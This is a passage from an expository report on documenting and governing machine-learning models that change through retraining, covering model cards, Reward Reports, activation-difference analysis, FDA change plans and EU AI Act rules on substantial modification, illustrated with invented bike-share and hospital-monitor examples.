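An old autoencoder can sometimes still reproduce the new model's activations. Tsatsos describes an earlier experiment in which Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on its base model, then measured how much of the chat model's ability to predict the next word survived. For Mistral-7B, the old autoencoder preserved 98.85%, almost the same as the 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For an early Gemma model, the old autoencoder reconstructed the activations poorly. A good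 reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that each feature still means the same thing. Tsatsos reports that, in work by Galichin and colleagues, features from base models remained relevant in chat models but became active in different patterns.

Compression may do less damage. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders trained on the original models still worked on the compressed ones, with only a slight loss of quality. Removing a quarter of an autoencoder's weights gave results comparable to training a new one, which would have taken far more compute.

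A developer can test a probe by running it on the same labelled prompts before and after an update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, which also includes the original model at lower numerical precision. If a release combines new training with lower precision, this comparison helps show which change affected the probe.

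### Finding out what an update taught a model

If a developer keeps the old version of a language model, comparing its activations with the new version's can reveal what the update taught. Minder, Dumas and colleagues did this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. Their method works as follows:

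1. Run the old and new versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the subject.
2. At each of the first five positions in the text, subtract the old activations from the new ones and average the differences.
3. Translate the average difference into words, or add it to the new model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the training taught.

The words included "culinary" for the model trained on cake baking, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for a model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

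To test whether this information is useful, Minder and colleagues gave it to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the old and new versions managed 39%, even with ten times as many prompts. For specific details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

The method works best on narrow updates, and most releases are broader. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, caused by every training example being about the same subject. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents mostly failed. Training a model to chat, which covers many subjects, left almost no readable traces. So a developer could use the comparison to check a small, specialised update, but finding nothing after a broad one would be weak evidence that the model hadn't changed.

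Chopra also found the main directions in which the activations had moved, and used them to list the features that training had switched on or off. Some of these were unrelated to the task, so a test of the task alone would not have revealed them.

### Four policies for old explanations

After a model update, a developer can regenerate an explanation, repair it, archive it with the version it describes, or promise to honour the advice it contained.

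| Policy | What it offers | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate | An accurate description of the current version | The current version and recent data | Advice may change while someone is following it |
| Repair | Advice that works for the current version | The old advice, the original case and the current version | The person has to learn of each change |
| Archive | A true account of a past decision | A record of the version, inputs and explanation | It gives no reliable advice about the future |
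| Honour | Advice that a person can safely act on | A record of the advice and a way to keep the promise | The developer may have to accept cases it would now reject |

**Regenerating** an explanation suits anyone who needs to know how the model works now. When people need accurate explanations, Ozechi recommends regenerating them after every update and using old ones only as a secondary source until the new ones are ready. A new explanation after every update would be little help to Alice, who needs months to follow the advice she received.

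Repairing an existing counterfactual makes most sense when the model changes gradually and good counterfactuals are hard to generate. After a sudden change, small steps may take a long time to reach a valid point, so generating a new counterfactual is probably better.

Archiving is the only policy that preserves the reason for a past decision. It takes little effort if the developer saves each explanation, with its date and version, when the decision is made.

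Honouring old advice shifts the risk from the person to the developer. The simplest way to do this is with a rule that overrides the model. The lender with the two decision trees could approve anyone who reached the old tree's limit by an agreed date, even though the new tree's limit is higher. It would make some loans that the new tree would reject, but the deadline would limit the cost. Ceccon and colleagues try to make such promises easier to keep by designing advice to stay valid for a fixed number of application rounds, but they tested this only in simulations.

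Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, propose another way. They see recourse as an implicit contract between the developer and the person who follows the advice. Since many models are usually about equally accurate, the developer can train several and choose the one that keeps the most old advice valid. If each new model has a probability p of accepting a particular person, and the models are independent, the probability that at least one of k models does so is

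1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, training ten models raises it from 50% to 99.9%.

But this promise covers only one person, and the developer has to use the same model for everyone. If 20 people each had an independent 50% chance of being accepted, the chance of a given model accepting them all would be about one in a million. Ganesh and colleagues therefore choose the model that keeps the largest share of advice valid. In experiments on 36 data sets, choosing among ten or a hundred models helped most where about half of the advice was valid to begin with, and hardly at all where almost none was. They acknowledge that equally good models may keep different people's advice valid, so the developer still has to decide whose advice to favour.

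They also argue against asking people to make bigger changes so that the advice stays valid. Robust advice directs people towards areas where most of the training data have favourable outcomes, and these areas tend to reflect how the majority behaves. In most of their experiments, the burden of following the advice differed more between groups when the advice was more likely to stay valid. Choosing a better model doesn't add to that burden.

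However, their experiments split each data set in half to represent the two periods, so they tested ordinary retraining, not drift. After a large change in P(Y|X), every accurate new model may reject applicants who followed the old advice. The lender could then keep its promise only by overriding the model, and would have to decide whether the promise justifies doing so.

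## Stating who a changing model is for and what it is for

Suppose the city's planning office uses the bike-share forecasts to choose which stations to close. Even if the forecasts are accurate and the planners have a faithful explanation of how f_260 produces them, this is a bad use. The forecaster predicts how many bikes riders will take, and riders can't take bikes from an empty station. When the harbour ran out by noon on that Saturday in May, the day's count stopped rising, however many people still wanted a bike. Planners who close the stations with the lowest forecasts could close some that most need more bikes. To prevent this, the operator has to tell people what the forecaster is for.

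### What intended use means

A model's intended use is the set of purposes, users and conditions for which its developer offers it. The developer decides this, so nobody can discover it by examining the model. The forecaster will return a number for any location, including a street corner with no station, but the operator has never offered it for choosing new sites. If an employee tested it on a neighbouring town's rides, the operator would know more about its accuracy but would still not have offered it to the town. The forecaster is also used for closing stations, although the operator never intended that use.

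A model's abilities, the tests its developer has run, its intended use and its actual use can all change separately. Retraining may change what the model can do and put the old tests out of date, but the intended use stays the same until the developer changes it. People can also find new uses for a model that hasn't changed at all. A developer should therefore look for intended uses that nobody has tested and for actual uses that nobody intended. When the operator discovers what the planners are doing, it could test whether the forecasts suit that purpose, or ask the planners to stop. It shouldn't just point to its statement of intended use, because that would let a developer escape blame by declaring a narrow use while knowing that most users ignore it.

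### Which parts of a model card go stale

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model card and recommended keeping it to one or two pages. Its section on intended use has three fields. The first is for primary intended uses, where the developer of a plant-recognition model would state whether it is for plants worldwide or only for those of the Pacific Northwest. The second is for primary intended users, who might be hobbyists or businesses. The third is for out-of-scope uses and contains warnings such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). This field was inspired by the labels on food and toys.

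Mitchell and colleagues describe intended use as the use cases that the developer envisioned during development. This suits a model that a developer finishes and then releases. In a model series, development never ends, so the statement needs a date. The card also has a field for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, but some fields need changing far more often than others:

| Field | Example for the bike-share forecaster | After a night's retraining |
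|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Deciding where to send vans | Still holds |
| Intended users | The operator's dispatchers | Still holds |
| Out of scope because of what the model predicts | Choosing stations to close | Still holds, since every version learns from the same kind of count |
| Out of scope because of poor accuracy | Stations less than two months old | Needs a new test, and may turn out too strict or too lax |
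| Version and date | f_0, 27 December 2025 | Wrong |
| Training data | Two years of rides | Slightly incomplete |
| Performance | Average error of 6 bikes | Unverified |

### One version, the whole series or the process

A statement about one version is the easiest to check. Anyone with f_260 and the right data can test whether its average error is 6 bikes. But the statement describes the model in use only until the next night, and a dispatcher won't read 365 such statements a year. Also, no one can check it later unless the operator keeps f_260. Storing old versions need not take much space. At 50 megabytes each, a year of them takes up about 18 gigabytes.

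A statement about the whole series gives the dispatcher a single answer that lasts. This works well for purposes, users and most exclusions, but badly for performance, because the series includes versions that don't exist yet. The operator can report that f_260 had an average error of 6 bikes, but can only promise that later versions will do about as well. The operator should also say what it will do if they don't.

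The third option is to describe the process that produces the versions, as regulators of medical devices do when they approve planned updates in advance. The operator might promise to hold back the past 28 days of rides from training and to use a new version only if its average error on those days is below 9 bikes. This covers future versions, so nobody has to write about each one. However, a version can pass the test and still fail in a way the test doesn't cover. On the morning the metro opens, the new version passes easily because all 28 days predate the metro. Users also have to trust the operator to follow the process, and reading about it does little to help a dispatcher understand a strange forecast.

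The three work best together. The operator can attach purposes, users and exclusions to the series, test results to the version, and release tests to the process. It then rewrites the statement only when it changes the purpose or the process, and software fills in the test results each night.

### Reward Reports

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, proposed that developers of such systems document what they are optimising and why, along with the conditions for revising the document. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a template, which they also recommend for ordinary models that a developer keeps retraining. It has six sections:

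- **System details:** who runs the system, for what period, and whom to contact.
- **Optimisation intent:** the goal, the measures of success and the known ways to fail.
- **Institutional interface:** whom the system affects and how they can contest its decisions.
- **Implementation:** the reward, the algorithm and the data, including how often the developer retrains the system and why.
- **Evaluation:** tests before release, and any unexpected behaviour afterwards.
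- **System maintenance:** when the developer will next revisit the report, which events require an earlier revision, and a changelog.

The last section differs most from a model card. A trigger for revision might be a safety measure crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the right to call for an audit. The developer records in the changelog what changed, when and why, and what it has learned from running the system.

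Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical traffic-control system on a California freeway. When the system does worse on the road than in simulation, a technical review finds that the simulated stretch of 500 metres was too short for realistic stop-and-go traffic to form. The developers lengthen it to 800 metres and log the change. A model card for the new version might include the new length but omit that the old one was a mistake.

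Gilbert and colleagues argue that publishing a new model card for every version isn't enough, because model cards don't record the developer's assumptions or what evidence would challenge them, and because users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes. These are fair criticisms of most cards, but a developer could put much of this information in the field on how a version differs from earlier ones. The advance commitment to dates and triggers for revision is the more important addition, because without it nobody can tell whether a revision is overdue.

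Gilbert and colleagues' main real example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. They wrote their report on it from public documents, with help from Meta's team. Users had to accept that the chatbot was for research only, so its intended use was clear in one respect. But as of September 2022, Meta could still reinterpret or reorder the chatbot's goals, such as keeping up a conversation and learning from feedback.

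The maintenance section was mostly a list of gaps. Meta had said it would retrain the model but had published no schedule and specified no event that would trigger a revision. Gilbert and colleagues could only suggest that a major public controversy might trigger one. By January 2023 there were no updates for the changelog. Filling in the template exposed several missing commitments that only Meta could have made.

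### Dynamic documentation

In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue that model cards would be of little use for BlenderBot 3 because it combines many models that depend on one another and on feedback from users. A separate card for each model would not explain how the whole system behaves. They also criticize Reward Reports for not tracking a system's performance on key measures over time. They propose combining the two approaches. Developers would take repeated snapshots of performance, sort users' feedback by standard measures such as accuracy, bias and toxicity, and use the results to revise a Reward Report regularly.

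Snapshots are easy for the bike-share operator, because the true counts arrive every morning, but harder for a chatbot. According to the BlenderBot 3 report, users of the largest model reacted positively to only about 4% of its messages and flagged about 1% as off topic. With so little feedback, the chatbot may have been considerably worse than these figures suggested. Feedback is worth collecting even where outcomes are known, because it can reveal unintended uses. For example, an email from a planner asking why the harbour's forecast is so low would show the operator that a planner is using the forecasts, which error figures could not reveal.

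Mehta and colleagues see both an encouraging example and a warning in environmental impact statements, which US agencies have had to write for major projects since the 1970s. The law made agencies respond to every public comment, which made their decisions more open. But agencies often ended up using the statements to justify projects, and the work grew. For one project in 2020, they received and answered about 59,000 comments. Mehta and colleagues only sketched their proposal for AI and did not build or test such a system.

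### How complete and current real documentation is

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and where a model's README file is displayed as its model card. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models there on 22 December 2025. About a third of them (753,881) had no README file. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) also found cards for about two thirds of models, with a median length of 238 words.

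Even long model cards often omit intended users, out-of-scope uses or a date. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words for *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), all from popular models and no more than one per organisation. All 48 gave the model's intended uses, but 29% didn't name its intended users, 40% had no out-of-scope uses and 37.5% had no date. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) likewise found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of 100 cards. Typical cards are probably worse than those 48, since a study cited in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that the 1,000 most downloaded models had better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded.

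There is less evidence on whether developers keep cards up to date. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. For 41% of the changes to files containing a model's weights (its learned parameters), neither the version name nor the documentation reflected the change. Major versions contained an average of 31 changes and minor versions 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. A user therefore can't infer from a small step in the version number that the model still suits the same purpose.

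On the other hand, *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research showing that, later in a model's life, a smaller share of developers' updates change its weights and a larger share change its documentation or settings. So some developers keep updating their model cards after release. But correcting a link also counts as a documentation update, so this doesn't show that the cards match the models. The research also suggests that many models on Hugging Face change less after a while, unlike a forecaster that changes every night. No comparable survey covers models like that forecaster, which mostly run inside companies.

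Documentation about a version is also of limited use if nobody can obtain that version later. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 large models that are trained on satellite images and other data about the Earth and that scientists can adapt to tasks such as mapping land cover. The developers of 26 had released no trained weights, so the reviewers rated only the other 63 on permanence. Of these, 61 (96.8%) had open code but no full permanent archive, one was closed, and only one (1.6%) had a full archive and a permanent identifier. The developers of seven (11%) had publicly committed to long-term support, through a versioned interface or a schedule for retiring old versions.

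The strict standard for a full archive required the paper, the model, the code and either the data or a way to recreate them. Some developers may have archived only the weights, which would be enough to check a past prediction. Public code alone is not enough, because its owner can delete or reorganise it. The review also found a mismatch between intended and likely users. For 70% of the models, the main documentation was a detailed README for readers with the same technical background as the developers, although the models are meant for ecologists and other environmental scientists.

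### Whether anyone will maintain such statements

The obvious objection is that documentation takes time. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who reuse them, and identified time pressure and technical complexity as reasons for incomplete documentation. If a careful revision took the bike-share operator two hours, revising the card for every nightly version would take 730 hours a year, or about 40% of a full-time job. This is a strong argument against writing a new card by hand for each version, but a much weaker one against a statement for the series with automatic nightly figures. Reviewing that statement twice a year would take about four hours, plus the time needed to set up and check the software.

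Toma and colleagues tested in two ways whether software could write the rest too. They first had a language model rearrange the 48 existing cards under standard headings, with instructions to add nothing. It still added unsupported content about intended users to 15 of them, typically a list like "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original named only some of these groups or none. They then had a newer model write cards from scratch, using each model's files and any associated papers. A panel of language models, including the one that wrote the cards, judged 26 of the 48 entirely correct and found one to three faulty sections in each of the others. Nobody checked these verdicts against the files by hand.

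Such a tool can confuse one version of a model with another. The generated card for Whisper large-v3, a speech-recognition model, said its audio input had 80 channels and cited the Whisper paper, but the model's settings file gives 128. The paper presumably describes an earlier version, for which 80 was correct.

Newer language models will probably make fewer such mistakes, and a tool that reads figures directly from test results can avoid most of them. But better software can't identify the intended users if the developer hasn't decided who they are. It can suggest an answer, flag the empty field, or search the logs for unexpected uses, but someone at the company has to make the decision and take responsibility for it.

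### A statement for the bike-share forecaster

On 13 September, the operator could publish the following:

| | |
|---|---|
| **Users** | Dispatchers employed by the bike-share scheme |
| **Use** | Deciding which of the scheme's 200 stations a van should supply that day |
| **Excluded uses** | Closing or siting stations, setting fares, assessing staff, and promising riders that a bike will be available |
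| **Version** | f_260, in use since 13 September 2026. Average error over the past 28 days: 6.4 bikes. Software updates this row every night, and the operator keeps each version for two years. |
| **What may change overnight** | The model's parameters, and so any forecast. The operator will not change the inputs, the type of model or the van threshold of 40 bikes without issuing a new statement. |
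| **Who hears of changes** | Dispatchers see the version number beside every forecast. They get a message if retraining moves a station's forecast by more than 10 bikes for the same inputs. |
| **What withdraws the statement** | For all stations: an average error above 9 bikes over 28 days, or no review by 13 March 2027. For one station: an average error above 15 bikes over 7 days, or the opening of a metro stop nearby. Dispatchers then use the fixed van timetable until the operator has reviewed the forecasts. |

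The separate limit for single stations matters because an average can hide a local failure. Suppose the metro raises the error at 20 stations from 6 bikes to 20, and the other 180 stay at 6. The average over all stations rises only to

(20 × 20 + 180 × 6) / 200 = 7.4

This is below 9, so the general limit would never cause the statement to be withdrawn. At each of the 20 stations, the seven-day average rises by 2 bikes a day and passes 15 on the fifth day, whereas a 28-day average would take 19 days. The shorter period causes more false alarms. If a festival produces an error of 80 bikes on one day and the error is 6 on the other six days, the seven-day average is 16.6 and the station goes back to the timetable unnecessarily. The operator can accept this because the timetable is a tolerable substitute.

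The opening of a metro stop is on the list because even five days of bad forecasts are avoidable when the cause is known in advance. The review date is there in case the operator forgets about the statement. If that happens, the statement lapses in March and dispatchers stop relying on the forecasts, whereas an ordinary model card would stay online and still look valid.

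## When an update requires a new statement of use

Under the bike-share operator's statement, the forecaster's parameters may change overnight, but a change of inputs, type of model or van threshold requires a new statement. The operator set that rule itself, and a less careful operator could have chosen almost any other. How much can a model change before it becomes a different model that someone has to assess afresh?

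One option is to require a new statement when the average gap between one version's predictions and the next's reaches a set limit, but many small updates can add up to a large change without any of them reaching it. Measuring every version against f_0 would catch this, but it would also flag good updates, because an accurate forecaster's predictions have to differ greatly from f_0's once the metro opens.

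The two most developed legal answers, in US rules on medical devices and in the EU's AI Act, compare an update with what the developer described in advance. They do not measure distance. The bike-share forecaster is not a medical device and almost certainly not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so a different invented example is more useful here. A company sells hospitals a ward monitor that reads patients' pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and warns nurses if an adult patient is likely to deteriorate within 12 hours. The company retrains the monitor's model every night.

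### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

Manufacturers generally have to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a new marketing submission when they want to modify a device significantly. If every new version of the ward monitor counted as a significant modification, its manufacturer would have to send 365 submissions a year. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer includes the plan in its original submission, and the FDA reviews both together. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

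In the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the recommended plan has three parts. For the ward monitor, they might look like this:

- **Planned modifications:** The company will retrain the model every night on new records of the same three inputs. The type of model and the patients it is for will stay the same.
- **Methods for developing, validating and implementing them:** The company keeps records of 1,000 past deteriorations out of training and runs each new version on them. A version goes into use only if it gives warning of at least 85% of them, with no more false alarms than before.
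- **Impact assessment:** The monitor should keep up with changes in treatment. The main risk is that a new version gets worse for some patients, so the company explains how its tests limit that risk.

Under this plan, the company may use a version that has learned from last night's records if it catches 88% of the test cases, but not if it catches 84%. If the company finds that the monitor can also pick out patients who are ready to go home, and wants to sell it for that purpose, it would need a new submission, because deciding whom to discharge is a significant new use that the plan doesn't describe.

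Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling. Users should learn from the label that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change how it performs. On a ward, this information would be more useful if the screen also showed the version number and the date of the last update.

The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that this text stayed close to the draft, and that the most noteworthy difference was a broader title covering AI in general instead of only machine learning. The FDA issued the present version in August 2025, and its website still listed that version as final in February 2026. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. A manufacturer could therefore propose a plan in another form, but would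 still have to persuade the FDA to authorise it.

### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Some are parts of products that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Others serve purposes that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. The company that sells a system under its own name is the provider, and an organisation that uses it is the deployer. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before release to show that it meets the requirements.

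The European Commission's text of *Article 3* contains the two definitions that matter most for updates. A system's **intended purpose** is the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A **substantial modification** is a change to the system after release that meets this condition:

not planned in the initial assessment AND (affects compliance with the high-risk requirements OR changes the intended purpose)

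A substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider doesn't have to start from scratch. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect.

*Article 43* has a special rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, from the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to fit the ward monitor's nightly retraining. If an engineer started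 each retraining by hand, one could argue that the monitor does not itself continue to learn. The result would probably be the same, because the general definition also exempts planned changes.

Under *Article 13*, the instructions for use that deployers receive must also describe the changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups and specify its input data. They also cover the setting, because they state the intended purpose, which includes the context of use. A hospital should therefore be able to read that the ward monitor changes every night, what limits apply to those changes, and which patients and wards the company offers it for.

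These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the date from which providers must comply but left both definitions and the rule on continued learning unchanged. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, providers must comply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the ward monitor.

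*Article 96* also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but sets no deadline. The Commission does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the separate question of which systems are high-risk.

### Disputed points in the EU rules

CERRE's June 2026 paper gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes alter both the system's purpose and its risks, so they would probably be substantial unless the initial assessment anticipated them.

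By making such a modification, the retailer becomes the provider of the modified system. Under the amended Act, the original vendor is no longer that system's provider, but it must give the retailer technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. CERRE points out that the retailer doesn't seem to have a direct duty to tell the vendor about the modification. A vendor that doesn't know about it can't warn the retailer that, for example, the system was never tested on attendance records.

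CERRE then changes the example to show where the rule becomes ambiguous:

- The retailer uses the system for all its jobs, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model regularly on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls that the vendor provides.
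- The vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model inside the system with a newer one, which changes the system's accuracy considerably.

In the third variant, the vendor built the control, so it must have foreseen that customers would move the cut-off, but it may have assessed only a few settings. It could avoid the dispute by stating the range it tested. The fourth variant is harder to plan for. A provider that writes "we may replace the underlying model" has foreseen the change but not determined its effects, so it would also have to commit to tests that any replacement must pass.

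An acceptable update to one system can also make another system worse. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a declared change plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This change is allowed on its own, but if the first system now correctly rates a patient as lower risk, the second may wait longer before raising an alarm, because its provider chose the alarm thresholds to suit the old ratings. Neither provider has made a substantial modification, and it is unclear who should test the combination.

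Testing an update can raise the same question as releasing it. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a provider sends a tenth of its users to a new version of a system already on sale, CERRE thinks this could count either as development or as deployment of a modified system. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems if there is a registered plan, oversight by the authorities and the consent of those involved.

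General-purpose chatbots pose a more basic problem because they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with. CERRE describes a company that licenses a chatbot for all its employees, some of whom start using it to compare job applicants. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. To decide whether someone who modifies the model inside such a chatbot becomes its provider, the Commission relies partly on how much computing power the modification used. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* describes the thresholds as relatively high, so few modifiers are likely to take on a provider's duties. Computing power is easy to measure, but it only roughly indicates how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a little training on a narrow subject can greatly change the model's answers on that subject.

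### Four updates to a ward monitor

The ward monitor shows how both sets of rules treat ordinary changes. Suppose it is documented for use with "adult patients on general wards", and its initial EU assessment includes the same change plan as its US submission.

| Change | US device rules | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly retraining on the same inputs | No new submission if the version passes the tests in the plan | Not substantial within the limits assessed at the start; unclear if accuracy falls for one group |
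| A replaced sensor | Fairly clear if the manufacturer makes the change, unclear if the hospital does | Unclear whether this changes the system or only its input |
| Extension to a second city | No new submission if the authorised use covers it | Depends on the wording of the purpose and on the training data |
| Different patients, same documents | No new submission | Not a substantial modification, but monitoring duties apply |

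**Nightly retraining** seems the easiest case, but an average can hide a problem. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 test cases are patients over 80, and that the current version catches 88% of deteriorations in both age groups. The next version catches 92% among younger patients and 72% among those over 80. Its overall rate is

0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 72% = 88%

so it passes. Under the US plan the company can use it, although the plan's tests have failed to limit the very risk that its impact assessment describes. Under the AI Act the answer is less clear. The company determined the retraining in advance, but not a fall of 16 percentage points for the oldest patients. CERRE holds that changes through learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, which in this case may not mention age. The instructions would also become wrong if they gave a figure for patients over 80. A separate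 minimum for each age group would settle the matter under both regimes.

Replacing a sensor can change a model's predictions even if the model stays the same. Suppose a hospital buys oxygen sensors that read two points higher than the old ones. A reading that would have been 91% is now 93%, so the monitor underestimates the danger to the patient. If the manufacturer adds support for the new sensor, it can check whether its US plan covers the change and, if not, whether the change is significant enough to need a submission. If the hospital swaps the sensors without telling anyone, the manufacturer has made no change of its own to assess.

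In the EU, much depends on the instructions. If they name the permitted sensors, the hospital is using the monitor outside its intended purpose and may have become the provider of a modified system. If they require only "blood oxygen in per cent", the hospital has followed them. By definition, a substantial modification must involve a change to the AI system, and it isn't obvious whether a sensor is part of that system. Nightly retraining makes the change of sensor harder to notice, because the model gradually learns from the new readings under a plan that specified the inputs would stay the same.

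**Extension to a second city** fairly clearly leaves the purpose unchanged, because the second city's hospitals also have adult patients on general wards. This depends more on the documents than on the cities. If the company had offered the monitor only for the three hospitals where it trained the model, the extension would change the purpose. CERRE accordingly sees the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers. It considers a move from one listed purpose to another to be substantial, but finds the threshold unclear when a provider widens the scope within a single purpose.

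The AI Act partly limits this freedom by requiring training data to take account of the geographical setting in which the provider intends the system to be used. A company that says its system is for all general wards but has data from only one city may therefore fail to comply from the start. In the US, too, the manufacturer must support the entire use for which it seeks authorisation. Neither rule specifies how different a second city must be before the company needs new data.

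**A drifting population** exposes the largest gap. Suppose the company stops retraining and keeps the version that catches 92% of deteriorations among younger patients and 72% among those over 80. The neighbourhood ages, and the share of deteriorations that occur in patients over 80 rises from 20% to 50%. The overall rate falls to

0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 72% = 82%

This is below the minimum of 85%, although the model and its documents haven't changed. Neither a US change plan nor the EU definition applies, because nobody has modified anything. Running the company's test again wouldn't reveal the problem, since only a fifth of its 1,000 past cases involve patients over 80. To find it, the company would need to test the model on current patients.

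The AI Act requires providers to collect and review experience from use so they can spot when corrective action is needed. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, from November 2026, explains that some deployers will also have to assess a system's effect on people's rights before using it, and update that information when it is out of date. The required information includes which groups of people the system is likely to affect. But this duty covers only some of the uses listed in the Act, so a hospital with a ward monitor would probably fall outside it.

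### Whether to approve changes in advance

The main argument for approving changes in advance is that manufacturers would otherwise often leave a model as it is. If every update needed a new assessment, the ward monitor's manufacturer would rarely or never update it, and the last case shows that a frozen model can become unsafe too. CERRE worries that a broad definition of substantial modification would deter companies from improving their systems. Change plans also make a manufacturer set its pass marks before it sees the results, so it can't quietly lower them for a version it wants to release.

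The strongest objection is that the reviewer approves versions that nobody has seen. The reviewer can judge only the tests, and a manufacturer that runs a test often enough will sometimes pass by luck. Suppose a version really catches 84% of deteriorations, just below the 85% minimum. It has about a one in five chance of catching at least 850 out of 1,000 random test cases. If the manufacturer tried ten such versions, each on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one would pass is about 90%. Using the same 1,000 cases every night makes the results less independent, but the manufacturer may then keep versions that happen to suit those cases. A plan for frequent updates therefore needs a stricter pass mark than a plan for one update, and a regular supply of new test cases.

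Small changes can add up, even if each is acceptable. CERRE suggests that the Commission could consider a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra work for companies. CERRE's members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series of papers, and companies like these stand to gain from its advice to leave routine updates alone. CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The proposed check would add to companies' work, so it is harder to dismiss as self-interested. The check need not take much work if the company has kept the version that was first assessed, since it could run that version and the current one once a year on data from the same recent patients.

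Advance approval also works only if someone is willing to reject a vague plan. In the US, the FDA reviews the plans. In the EU, outside assessors check many medical devices, but providers do their own conformity assessments for most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including recruitment. A provider could describe its future updates so broadly that almost any change would count as planned, and outsiders might not object until the system had caused harm.

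Nightly retraining can be allowed despite these objections, but they are reasons to approve a plan only if it limits the results of an update as well as the method, and only for a fixed period. The ward monitor's plan could set a minimum level of performance for patients over 80 and expire after two years unless the company showed that its test cases still resembled the patients on the wards.

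## Stating the places and times for which a model is valid

In its documents, the company offers the ward monitor for "adult patients on general wards" without naming a place or a date. A doctor in another country could reasonably conclude that it suits her ward, even if the company has tested it only in three hospitals in one city. To prevent this, the company would have to state the monitor's range of validity, meaning the places, times and conditions in which it claims the monitor performs as stated.

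### Four ranges that are easy to confuse

A single range in a model's documentation, such as "the whole city, 2024 to 2026", could mean at least four things. Suppose the bike-share operator now trains each version on two years of rides and holds back the latest 28 days for testing. Out of curiosity, an employee has also run f_260 for every street corner in the city and mapped the results.

| Range | What it covers | For f_260 |
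|---|---|---|
| Training range | Where and when the training data come from | The scheme's stations, 16 August 2024 to 15 August 2026 |
| Test range | Where and when someone measured the model's error | The same stations, 16 August to 12 September 2026 |
| Prediction range | Where and when someone has applied the model | Every street corner, for 13 September 2026 |
| Permitted range | Where and when the developer allows its use | Stations at least two months old, until 13 March 2027 |

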